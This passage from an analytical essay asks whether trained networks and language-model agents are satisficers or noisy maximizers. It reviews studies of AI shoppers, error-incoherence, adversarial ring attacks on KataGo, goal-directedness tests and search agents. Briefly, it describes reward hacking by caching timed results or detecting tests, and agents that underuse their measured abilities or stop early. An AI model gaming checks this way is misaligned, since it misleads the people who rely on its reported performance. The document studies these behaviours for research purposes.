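If options worth 8 and 10 are both good enough, a satisficer that searches a list from the top always takes whichever comes first. In the basic form of noisy maximization, the order doesn't affect the probability of choosing each option. In an experiment by Caplin and colleagues, about half the participants searched from top to bottom, and those participants did worse when the best option was further down the screen.

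Language models acting as shoppers respond strongly to order, but this doesn't prove that they have an aspiration level. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopper took the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else favored either option. If the order alternates, a shopper that always takes the first product chooses each product half the time, which looks like the satisficer's even split between the 10 and the 8.

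*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects that differed widely between models. The researchers modeled the choices with a conditional logit, which is essentially the softmax, with price, ratings and position all contributing to an option's score. A preference for certain positions is therefore consistent with noisy maximization. If our noisy maximizer adds 2 points to the score of whichever option comes first, then putting the 8 first makes it as attractive as the 10, and each gets 47% of the choices.

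The better test is to put a bad action first. With the 5 at the top of the list, the satisficer skips it and takes the next acceptable action. The noisy maximizer with the position bonus takes the 5 about 16% of the time, up from 7%. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes shopping assistants that in some conditions accepted the first proposal every time, and calls this satisficing with the first acceptable offer. That reading would need evidence that the assistants turn down a first proposal that is poor enough.

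Repeating the same choice separates random error from the other explanations. If a program returns the most frequent of 100 choices, the noisy maximizer has almost no shortfall left. The satisficer's most frequent choice is equally likely to be the 10 or the 8, so its average shortfall remains 1. The biased maximizer takes the 8 every time. Repetition therefore can't distinguish an aspiration level from a consistent mistake, and how much of a language model's error it removes has to be measured.

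### Running the tests on a network

These tests would make almost any trained network look like a satisficer if applied carelessly. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch parcels from a warehouse, and the manager decides that one type is now worth 20 instead of 10. If the camera image doesn't show the new value, a robot that took this type half the time will still do so, and its shortfall will rise from 1 to 6, just as the satisficer's did. But a frozen policy won't respond to a change that is missing from its input, whether it is a satisficer or a noisy maximizer.

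The experimenter can put the value into the network's input, for example by giving a shopping agent prices or a chess network a board on which an extra piece makes one move stronger. Abels and colleagues stated in the prompt what each model should value and varied the stakes, so their method could be extended by adding a rule with a threshold. A useful first check is to change the best action's value to 0. Both a satisficer and a noisy maximizer should then abandon that action. If the policy keeps taking it, the policy isn't using the stated values, and the other tests are meaningless. The new values should also lie within the range used in training. A network trained only on values up to 10 might ignore a 20 simply because it never learned to respond to values that high.

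If the value can't be given to the network as input, the network has to be retrained with the new rewards, which tests the training process together with the policy. With a pass/fail reward and a bar of 7, the best action earns 1 whether its value is 10 or 20, so retraining gives it no extra push. If the reward equals the value and the policy splits its choices evenly between the best action and the 8, the earlier formula gives a push toward the best action of 0.5 × (10 − 9) = 0.5 before the change and 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 3 after it. A network that had stalled because the signal was weak would now learn six times as fast. The experimenter should train several copies from different random starts to avoid mistaking one lucky run for a response to the new rewards.

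The rest of the procedure is simpler for networks than for people, because the experimenter can often read the action probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated attempts. The experimenter should shuffle the order of the options and build many different situations with the same four values, because a network may repeat the same error whenever it gets the same input. The experimenter can then vary the second action's value in small steps, first with the best action worth 10 and again with it worth 12. To compare a softmax and a blurred threshold fairly, the experimenter should fit both to half of these value settings and compare their predictions for the other half, rather than rely on a close fit to the original choices.

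A soft objective is a training objective that rewards randomness. If approximation noise happens to follow the softmax, changing the values can't separate it from the effect of a soft objective, so one has to change the network or the objective instead. A larger network with enough data should reduce only the noise, and retraining with a lower temperature should reduce only the shortfall that comes from the objective.

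The table gives the predictions for four pure cases when the network either receives the changed values as input or is retrained on them. The approximation noise follows a softmax with temperature T = 2.3, and the soft objective has the same temperature. The consistent mistake overrates the second action by 3. Each change starts from the original values.

| Change | Aspiration level of 7 | Approximation noise | Soft objective | Consistent mistake |
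|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the 10 half the time, shortfall 1 | Takes the 10 65% of the time, shortfall 1 | Takes the 10 65% of the time, shortfall 1 | Always takes the 8, shortfall 2 |
| The 10 becomes 20 | Takes it half the time, shortfall 6 | Takes it 99% of the time, shortfall 0.1 | Takes it 99% of the time, shortfall 0.1 | Always takes it, shortfall 0 |
| The 8 becomes 6 | Drops it, shortfall 0 | Takes it 13% of the time, shortfall 1.1 | Takes it 13% of the time, shortfall 1.1 | Drops it, shortfall 0 |
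| The second action's value falls in small steps | Sharp drop at 7, wherever the best action is | Gradual decline | Gradual decline | Sharp drop at 3 below the best action |
| Every value rises by 3 | Takes the best three equally often, shortfall 2.3 | No change | No change | No change |
| The 5 comes first in the list | Never takes the 5 | No change, unless position adds to the score | No change, unless position adds to the score | No change, unless the mistake concerns position |
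| Program returns the most frequent of many attempts | Average shortfall stays at 1 | Shortfall close to 0 | Shortfall close to 0 | Shortfall stays at 2 |
| Larger network with enough data | No change | Shortfall shrinks | No change | Shortfall shrinks only if lack of capacity caused the mistake |
| Lower temperature in the training objective | No change | No change | Shortfall shrinks | No change |

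## Are the errors of trained models random or consistent?

In the simplest version of noisy maximization, a policy's errors vary from one attempt to the next. A mistake that the policy makes every time needs a different explanation. Researchers can find out which kind of error a model makes by giving it the same task many times and seeing how much its answers vary.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this question in language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. The idea comes from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the paper, who argued that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

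### Splitting error into bias and variance

Their method splits a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average.

In the four-action example, we can measure error as the average squared shortfall. A policy that always takes the 8 falls short by 2 every time, so its error is 4, all of it from bias. The satisficer with an aspiration level of 7 falls short by 0 or 2, each half the time, so its error is 2. Its average shortfall is 1, so its bias² is 1. Its shortfall on each attempt is 1 above or below that average, so its variance is also 1.

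| Chooser | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, A = 7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Noisy maximizer, T = 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 74% |
| Always takes the 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0% |

The satisficer has a lot of variance because it chooses at random between two acceptable actions. The noisy maximizer's errors are all random, but it still has some bias because no action is better than the 10, so its errors can't cancel out. So a large share of variance doesn't show that a model is a noisy maximizer, and some bias doesn't rule it out.

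Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They measured it on multiple-choice questions about graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and on safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025.

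Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used 10 different sets of sample questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each. They also tested one model with 100 attempts per question. The averages over all questions settled at about 30 attempts, though estimates for individual questions may need more.

On SWE-bench, each automatic test of the model's code either passes or fails, which makes the share of error due to variance easy to interpret. Suppose the code passes a particular test in 24 of 30 attempts. The error is 0.2, bias² is 0.2² = 0.04, and variance is the remaining 0.16, so the share is 80%, the same as the pass rate. For a single test, then, the share is the chance that a new attempt would succeed after one has failed.

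### Longer reasoning and larger models

When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, the share of error due to variance rose with reasoning length. The same happened on SWE-bench when they sorted tasks by the number of actions the model took. The results for the safety questions were noisier.

One critic called this trivially obvious, since models make more random mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean a larger random share, and on a single programming test, a lower pass rate makes that share smaller.

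The researchers also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Both groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had a much larger random share. The question's difficulty can't explain this difference, but longer reasoning may not be the cause either, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where it is already unsure. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

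The effect of model size was less uniform. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As models grew, the random share of the error fell on the easiest questions but rose on the hardest, because there the consistent part of the error shrank faster than the random part. The researchers describe this trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

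The random share of error can rise even as random error falls. Suppose that, from a small model to a larger one, bias² falls from 1 to 0.25 and variance falls from 1 to 0.5. The total error falls from 2 to 0.75, but the random share rises from 50% to 67%.

Critics accused the researchers of emphasizing the cases in which the random share of the error rose with model size. In the Gemma 3 models, for instance, that share fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. One of the researchers replied that the relationship with size was complex, but that greater size did not consistently reduce the random share. He considered the relationship between the random share and task length extremely robust.

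Noisy maximization predicts the fall in total error. But multiple-choice questions are a poor test for an aspiration level, because only one answer is right and no other could be good enough. A satisficer with any sensible standard would therefore aim for the same answer as a maximizer.

### Averaging several answers

Hägele and colleagues also tested how much averaging helps. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option, and averaged these probabilities over groups of E answers. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers therefore leaves about 3% of the variance of a single answer.

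Averaging any independent attempts produces this result, so it would hold for a satisficer too. If we average our satisficer's shortfall over 100 attempts, its variance falls from 1 to 0.01 and its bias² stays at 1. The random share drops from 50% to about 1%, though the satisficer still chooses the same way.

Returning the noisy maximizer's most frequent answer would remove its shortfall, but averaging its attempts leaves the shortfall at 1. Some of the bias that remains after averaging may therefore come from random errors.

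One of the researchers' alternative measures, which comes closer to separating the two, sets the bias to 1 if the option with the highest average probability is wrong and to 0 if it is right. By this measure too, both bias and variance rose on questions that took the models longer, though variance rose more steeply. Repetition would remove much of the error on these questions, but the models also settled on the wrong answer more often.

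Combining attempts only works if the task allows more than one. For example, a model can answer an exam question 32 times and combine the answers, but it can't combine 32 emails after sending them.

### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

The closest thing to a direct test of noisy maximization in the paper is an experiment on a problem with a known optimum. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. The function is

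$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\mathsf T} M (x-b)$$

where x is a position described by four numbers and b is the lowest point. The matrix M sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. With two numbers instead of four, the function would look like a long, narrow valley. It curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest, which makes it harder to follow to the bottom.

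The researchers trained transformers to imitate a program that always takes a step of length 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent. They recorded 20,000 runs of the program, each 4,096 steps long, and set aside a tenth for testing. They wrote every position and step as a string of digits, and trained the transformers to predict the digits of the next step from the current position. The transformers ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters.

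They then ran each trained network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions, with every step beginning where the network's previous step ended. Here, bias measures how far the average final position is from the lowest point, and variance measures how widely the final positions scatter around their average.

Larger networks ended lower in the valley, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Small networks followed the correct path for a while, then lost it and stalled. The researchers concluded that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

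This supports the idea that the shortfall is error that shrinks as the network grows. A network with a fixed standard of "low enough" would stop at the same height whatever its size. But these networks had little chance to learn such a standard, because the program they copied never stops at a satisfactory height. It keeps taking steps of the same length, so it can't settle exactly at the bottom either.

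All the variance in this experiment comes from the different starting positions. The networks always output the most probable digit, so a network that starts twice from the same position ends in the same place both times.

Because of this, a perfectly consistent error can count as variance. Suppose a network always stops 1 meter before the bottom of a valley. It ends 1 meter west of the bottom when it starts from the west, and 1 meter east when it starts from the east. If half the starts are on each side, the average final position is at the bottom, so the bias is zero and all the error is variance.

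A satisficer that stopped as soon as its error was low enough would produce the same result, so we can't use the split between bias and variance to tell it apart from a noisy maximizer. The better evidence against a fixed aspiration level is that total error fell as the networks grew.

Errors can also accumulate during the task. Each step takes 28 digits and signs, so a full run takes about 57,000 passes through the network, and every mistake changes where the next step starts. A policy that chooses a single action in one pass doesn't have this problem.

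Critics objected that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing another goal, so they thought the experiment provided almost no evidence about whether a superhuman system would pursue the wrong goal. One of the researchers replied that trends measured in small systems often hold in much larger ones, and that he trusted them more than thought experiments. The critics seem right about the cause of the shortfall. A network that loses the path because it is too small is neither satisficing nor maximizing with random noise.

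### What the measure leaves out

Outside this experiment, Hägele and colleagues took repeated answers from fixed models instead of training the same model several times. They varied the random draws and, for some tasks, the sample questions in the prompt. If training happened to leave a model overrating one kind of answer, all its answers share that mistake and the method counts it as bias, even though another copy trained from a different random start might overrate something else.

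The paper cites Bui and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained with different random seeds, but otherwise identically, can have the same accuracy and still disagree on 70% of individual predictions. A network can therefore make the same mistake consistently even if the mistake is a result of the random seed used in training.

Bias also covers every kind of consistent deviation, including those caused by missing information, a network that is too small, or a habit copied from the training examples. A satisficer that searches a list from the top and always stops at the same acceptable action would also contribute to bias. The researchers suggest separating bias due to a badly specified training objective from bias relative to that objective, but neither part corresponds to an aspiration level.

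Some of the variance comes from the sampling temperature. The researchers sampled Qwen3's answers at 0.6, as its developers recommend, and a lower temperature would generally make the answers vary less. In some tasks, varying is also the best strategy. An ideal rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random and, as one critic pointed out, would count as highly incoherent.

The word "incoherent" caused much of the dispute. Critics noted that a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of zero, while an almost perfect model can score close to 100% if its few errors are random. The researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion. They revised their blog post to clarify that they measured only the makeup of the errors, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

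The paper also includes a survey that Sohl-Dickstein had published with his essay. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explains their behavior. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These are impressions from 11 people, however, and an organization can look incoherent because it has many goals, even if it pursues all of them well.

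### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Go programs make a consistent error that has nothing to do with an aspiration level. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and a search to look ahead. Its developers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

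In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the attacker, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games while using 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs can beat it.

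The weakness extends beyond one unusual sequence of moves. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from records of the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either program.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A satisficer accepts an option it knows is not the best, but KataGo's estimate was wrong. A higher standard wouldn't have helped, because an estimated 99% chance of winning meets almost any standard.

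More search helped, but much less than we would expect if the errors were random. When Wang and colleagues increased the search about 2,400-fold, to 10 million visits, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Averaging 2,400 independent estimates would have removed almost all their random error. A search does more than average, but it uses the same network to judge every position, so it can repeat the same misjudgment thousands of times.

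### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022, its developers set 0.08% of these games to start from positions where the attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The training worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

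Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two other defenses. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives the share of games won by an attacker trained or retrained against each network, along with the original result.

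| Network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, before repairs | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | not given | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | not given | 42% at 65,536 visits |
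| Vision transformer | not given | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The rows show that every defended network still lost many games to some version of the ring attack, even with enough search to play at least as well as top human players. We can't tell from them whether KataGo was getting better or worse at resisting attacks, because the attackers differ and some had much more training than others.

The training protected the network much better against known attacks than against new ones. After the nine rounds, the network beat all the earlier attackers, but it lost to the newest one and to another that the researchers had trained separately. The separate attacker was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the network, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so in this case a moderate amount of search prevented most of the losses.

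KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type of network learns a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Because the vision transformer has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues concluded that the type of network wasn't the cause. They suspect the training method. A program that only plays against itself may seldom face an opponent that exploits the mistake, so training does little to correct it.

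They also found a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it became less effective as KataGo searched more.

KataGo was already superhuman when researchers found these weaknesses, so a consistent error can persist while average play improves greatly, even in a model with no aspiration level.

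The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so their results don't settle whether the ring attack still works on current ones. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited the attacks as a known weakness of KataGo. The KataGo developers have also kept finding other errors. In February 2026, they expanded their collection of analyzed openings for the small 9×9 board by about 70% and resolved various blind spots. Some lines of play that they had judged to be draws turned out to be wins or losses, and vice versa.

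## Do language-model agents stop once a result is good enough?

A language-model agent, unlike a policy that answers in one pass, has a search it can cut short. It works in many steps, with a program carrying out each action and returning the result, and it can usually choose to check once more, ask another seller or hand in its work. Simon's house seller faces the same kind of decision, so an agent could be a satisficer in Simon's original sense.

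### Unused ability and missing ability

An agent that hands in poor work may have stopped too soon, or it may have been unable to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two explanations. They measured each model's abilities on small tasks, then calculated how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully. Their score for goal-directedness is

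$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

R<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average result, R<sub>random</sub> is the average result of random choices, and R<sub>full</sub> is the best average result possible with the model's measured abilities. The score is 1 if the model uses its abilities fully and 0 if it does no better than chance.

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. A random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, the tallest pair makes 17.5 cm, and the model would average 17 cm if it measured the blocks as carefully as it can. If it averages 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over a random pair out of the 2 cm it could have gained, so it scores 0.75. Its shortfall from the tallest tower is 1 cm, half from missing ability and half from unused ability. A less capable model that can average at most 16 cm, and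 does, scores 1 even though its towers are shorter.

Everitt and colleagues used four tasks of this kind.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the lower tower is as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
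| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite random disturbances and distracting text | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model can take any number of measurements. For a 9 cm block, one measurement is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine by about 0.3 cm.

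To find R<sub>full</sub> for Information Gathering, the researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder 10,000 times, each time adding errors from this record to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that looked tallest. This builder is a noisy maximizer, so a model that scores below 1 does worse than this noise can explain.

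The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each task with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds per task. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. No model clearly used its full ability on Information Gathering or the Combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could be due to chance.

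Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Two of the readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, far too close to show which block was taller, and another was 11.32 cm, more than any block's true height. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it didn't, and the towers it built weren't the best possible.

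Taking fewer measurements isn't always a mistake, though. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, then took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the tallest possible tower. The goal-directedness score is better evidence than the number of measurements because it depends on the towers the model builds.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In a separate test, a tower collapsed while the model was building it, and the models more willing to rebuild it were mostly those with higher scores. How much ability goes unused therefore seems to depend partly on the model, but a ranking doesn't show whether it goes unused because the models stop once a result is good enough.

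### Why would a model measure too little?

A fixed standard of precision doesn't explain the drop in measurements. A model that measured until its estimates were within 0.3 cm would do so in both small and large tasks, except for blocks that were clearly too short to matter. The score can detect a standard only if that standard becomes looser as the task grows. If the model stopped at 0.3 cm in both tasks, 0.3 cm would be recorded as the limit of its ability in the small task, and the model would score 1 on the large one.

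Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have fine-tuned the models to keep their output short and finish tasks promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block many times. Repeated measurements are also easy to skip, because a model can build a tower after measuring each block once but can't build it without stacking the blocks. A model with this preference would be giving up precision to keep its output short, which is closer to maximizing a different objective than to satisficing.

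But a preference for short answers may not explain everything. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could build about as well within the larger task as when building was the whole task.

The models may also have copied how much effort people usually make. When asked only for the height of one block, Gemini 1.5 Flash took two readings, then a third "for good measure", and submitted the average, as many people would. But in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), most of the models did better than people and used noticeably different strategies on tasks including the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn from experience which decks of cards pay best. This weakens the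 general idea that models inherit human standards, though a card game doesn't test how long someone will keep measuring a block.

Difficulty in combining subtasks is harder to rule out. Everitt and colleagues judged from the records of the runs that the models nearly always had the right overall approach. To check whether long conversations were the problem, they also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they handled the whole task themselves, so conversation length doesn't fully explain their poor results. But these instructions also told the models what to do next, which would help a model that can do each part but manages its own work badly, even if its effort didn't change.

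Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on Information Gathering when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what it was capable of. If the model were stopping at a standard that ignored the stakes, neither prompt would have changed its performance. The results are consistent with a standard that rises with encouragement, but also with a preference for brevity that instructions partly override.

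### Mistakes that look like low effort

An agent that misreads a maze's map can take a poor route that looks careless. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by looking at an agent's internal activations as well as its moves. The agent, based on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. It saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time.

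The researchers used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs per grid. The agent made a smaller share of optimal moves as the grids became larger and had more walls. Its moves also varied more between runs on harder grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to read the agent's position, the goal and its planned moves from its activations. They could recover a rough map, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with it. If the map puts the goal one square too far to the left, a move that looks like a detour may be the best one given that map. The shortfall then comes from an error in how the agent represents its situation. The probes don't show that the agent compares routes by value, but errors in the map could plausibly explain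 its poor moves without an aspiration level.

Low effort is harder to separate from missing ability on real software. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 498 tasks in which an agent must make a slow program run faster without breaking it. The score is the agent's speedup divided by an expert's, so an agent that makes a program 1.2 times as fast when the expert makes it 5 times as fast scores 0.24. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best of 15 models, scored 0.225 overall.

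Ma and colleagues describe a "convenience bias", in which agents make small changes that work for the given input while experts make deeper changes to the program. This resembles taking an action worth 8 when one worth 10 is available. But agents also had trouble finding the parts of the program that the experts had improved, so in some cases they may have missed the better option rather than settled for a worse one.

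The overall ratio also understates what the agents typically achieved, because it is a harmonic mean, which gives heavy weight to bad results. For two tasks with ratios of 1 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Changes that broke the program also count as poor results, although they have nothing to do with stopping early.

Some agents stop working when they could continue. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents tried to turn a language model's abilities into cheaper tools that could do the same work. They had a limited budget and could mark the task complete at any time. Of 60 runs, 21 ended because the budget ran out, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked the task complete early.

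In 48 of the 60 runs, the tool performed clearly worse than the underlying model handling the task directly. When the researchers removed the budget limit to give the agents more time, some improved substantially, but most of the gap remained. This suggests that early stopping was only part of the problem. Marking a task complete also doesn't show that the agent had compared its result with any standard.

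### What happens when there are more options?

Shopping agents offer a closer parallel to Simon's house seller. *Magentic Marketplace* describes a simulated market in which assistants buy meals or building work for customers. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The assistants are told to find the business that meets all the requirements at the lowest price.

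A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the items' average price, minus what the customer pays. If the items cost $10 on average, buying them for $9 is worth $11 to the customer, and buying them for $12 is worth $8. If the customer wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, a $9 purchase is worth −$9.

The assistants chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, 60% when hiring contractors, but it still accepted the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third. The leading models showed little preference for the business listed first in the search results, so how quickly a business replied seems to have mattered more than where it was listed.

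The researchers call this satisficing, but their description of the test doesn't show that later proposals were better. In the related test of search results, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were identical too, a maximizer would lose nothing by taking the first one.

The experiment with longer search results is more informative. When the number of results increased from 3 to 100, the total value to customers in one market fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to better purchases.

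The researchers suspect that a longer list led assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose early offers they then accepted. An assistant with a stable standard should have rejected those offers and kept looking. If these assistants had an aspiration level, it was very low or they applied it unreliably. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the search returned only the three best matches, but even an assistant that accepts almost anything can do well if every option is good.

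Agents can also fall short because they never try the best option. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on a game with 10 or 20 buttons. Each button has its own average payoff, which the agent can learn only by pressing it, and the agent has 50 presses. On average, the largest model tried 6.5 buttons when there were 10 and about 9 when there were 20. It soon settled on the best button it had tried, though an untried one might have been better.

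A fixed standard could produce both numbers. Suppose each button has a one-in-ten chance of being good enough, and the agent tries new buttons until it finds one that is. It would try 6.5 buttons on average when there are 10 and 8.8 when there are 20. The first good enough button would also be the best one it had tried, because all the earlier ones fell below its standard. So the choice that Schmied and colleagues call greedy could come from satisficing.

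Adding the same amount to every payoff would also help distinguish a satisficer from an agent that explores for a few presses and then picks the best button so far. A satisficer with a fixed standard would explore less, while the other agent would behave as before.

In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to use a standard method that gives little-tried buttons a bonus. The model identified the correct button in 87% of its calculations. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and about 60% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. This suggests a problem with acting on the calculation. An aspiration level alone seems unlikely to have caused it, because the instructions gave the model a different rule and the model had worked out what that rule required.

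Most of the shortfall disappeared when the researchers had the agent try every button once at the start. The largest model then came close to the standard method's results, so it could generally choose well among buttons it had tried. Rewarding a model for each new button, rather than training it on the payoffs alone, increased the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. Training can therefore change how much a model explores, which would be true whether the model had learned an aspiration level or a habit.

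### Agents that go on too long

An agent that satisfices would stop working once it had a sufficient answer. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested agents that answered questions using a search tool. The researchers sometimes made the tool return irrelevant text, and after each search they asked the agent whether the result was useful. The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching.

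After five consecutive useless results, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer all 284, it got 114 right, so it could already have given a sufficient answer to those. It still lacked a correct answer to the other 170, where more searching would have been reasonable if the tool had been working.

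The basic prompt didn't mention that the number of actions was limited or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. When the prompt included this information, the smaller models usually answered on their last permitted action. When the limit was doubled, they answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many searches but got no more questions right. A later deadline alone would not change the aspiration level for an answer.

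Changing the penalty for searching didn't produce a stable standard for when to answer either. When each search carried a penalty of 5% of the reward for a correct answer, the smaller models still waited for the deadline, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, whatever the evidence. A prompt that told the models to answer after five useless results in a row only partly worked.

The same model can stop too late or too early, depending on the setting. When a tool kept failing, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 11% of questions without its reasoning mode and 97% with it. But when the tool began working after two failures, the model in reasoning mode answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result. In both modes, when it stopped did not reliably depend on whether it had enough evidence.

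Other agents do work that the task doesn't require, so they neither stop at a good enough result nor maximize the stated objective. In one version of Arghal and colleagues' grid game, the grid contained a key but no door. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. In the simulated market, Qwen3-14B sometimes made repeated purchases with no clear basis.

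Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its score without doing the intended work. Ma and colleagues designed their test program to reject changes that save a result once and reuse it each time the program is timed, or that detect when a test is running. An agent could use such a trick to maximize its measured speed, or only to reach a score that it treats as sufficient. To tell which, one would have to see whether it kept looking for larger gains after the trick had worked.

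### Changing the standard directly

No known study directly varies a language model's aspiration level, which is how good a result has to be for the model to accept it. Shinriki and colleagues vary an aspiration level, but in a learning rule that includes it as a setting. For language models, encouraging prompts and search costs change the stakes, and longer lists change the options, but none of these sets the aspiration level.

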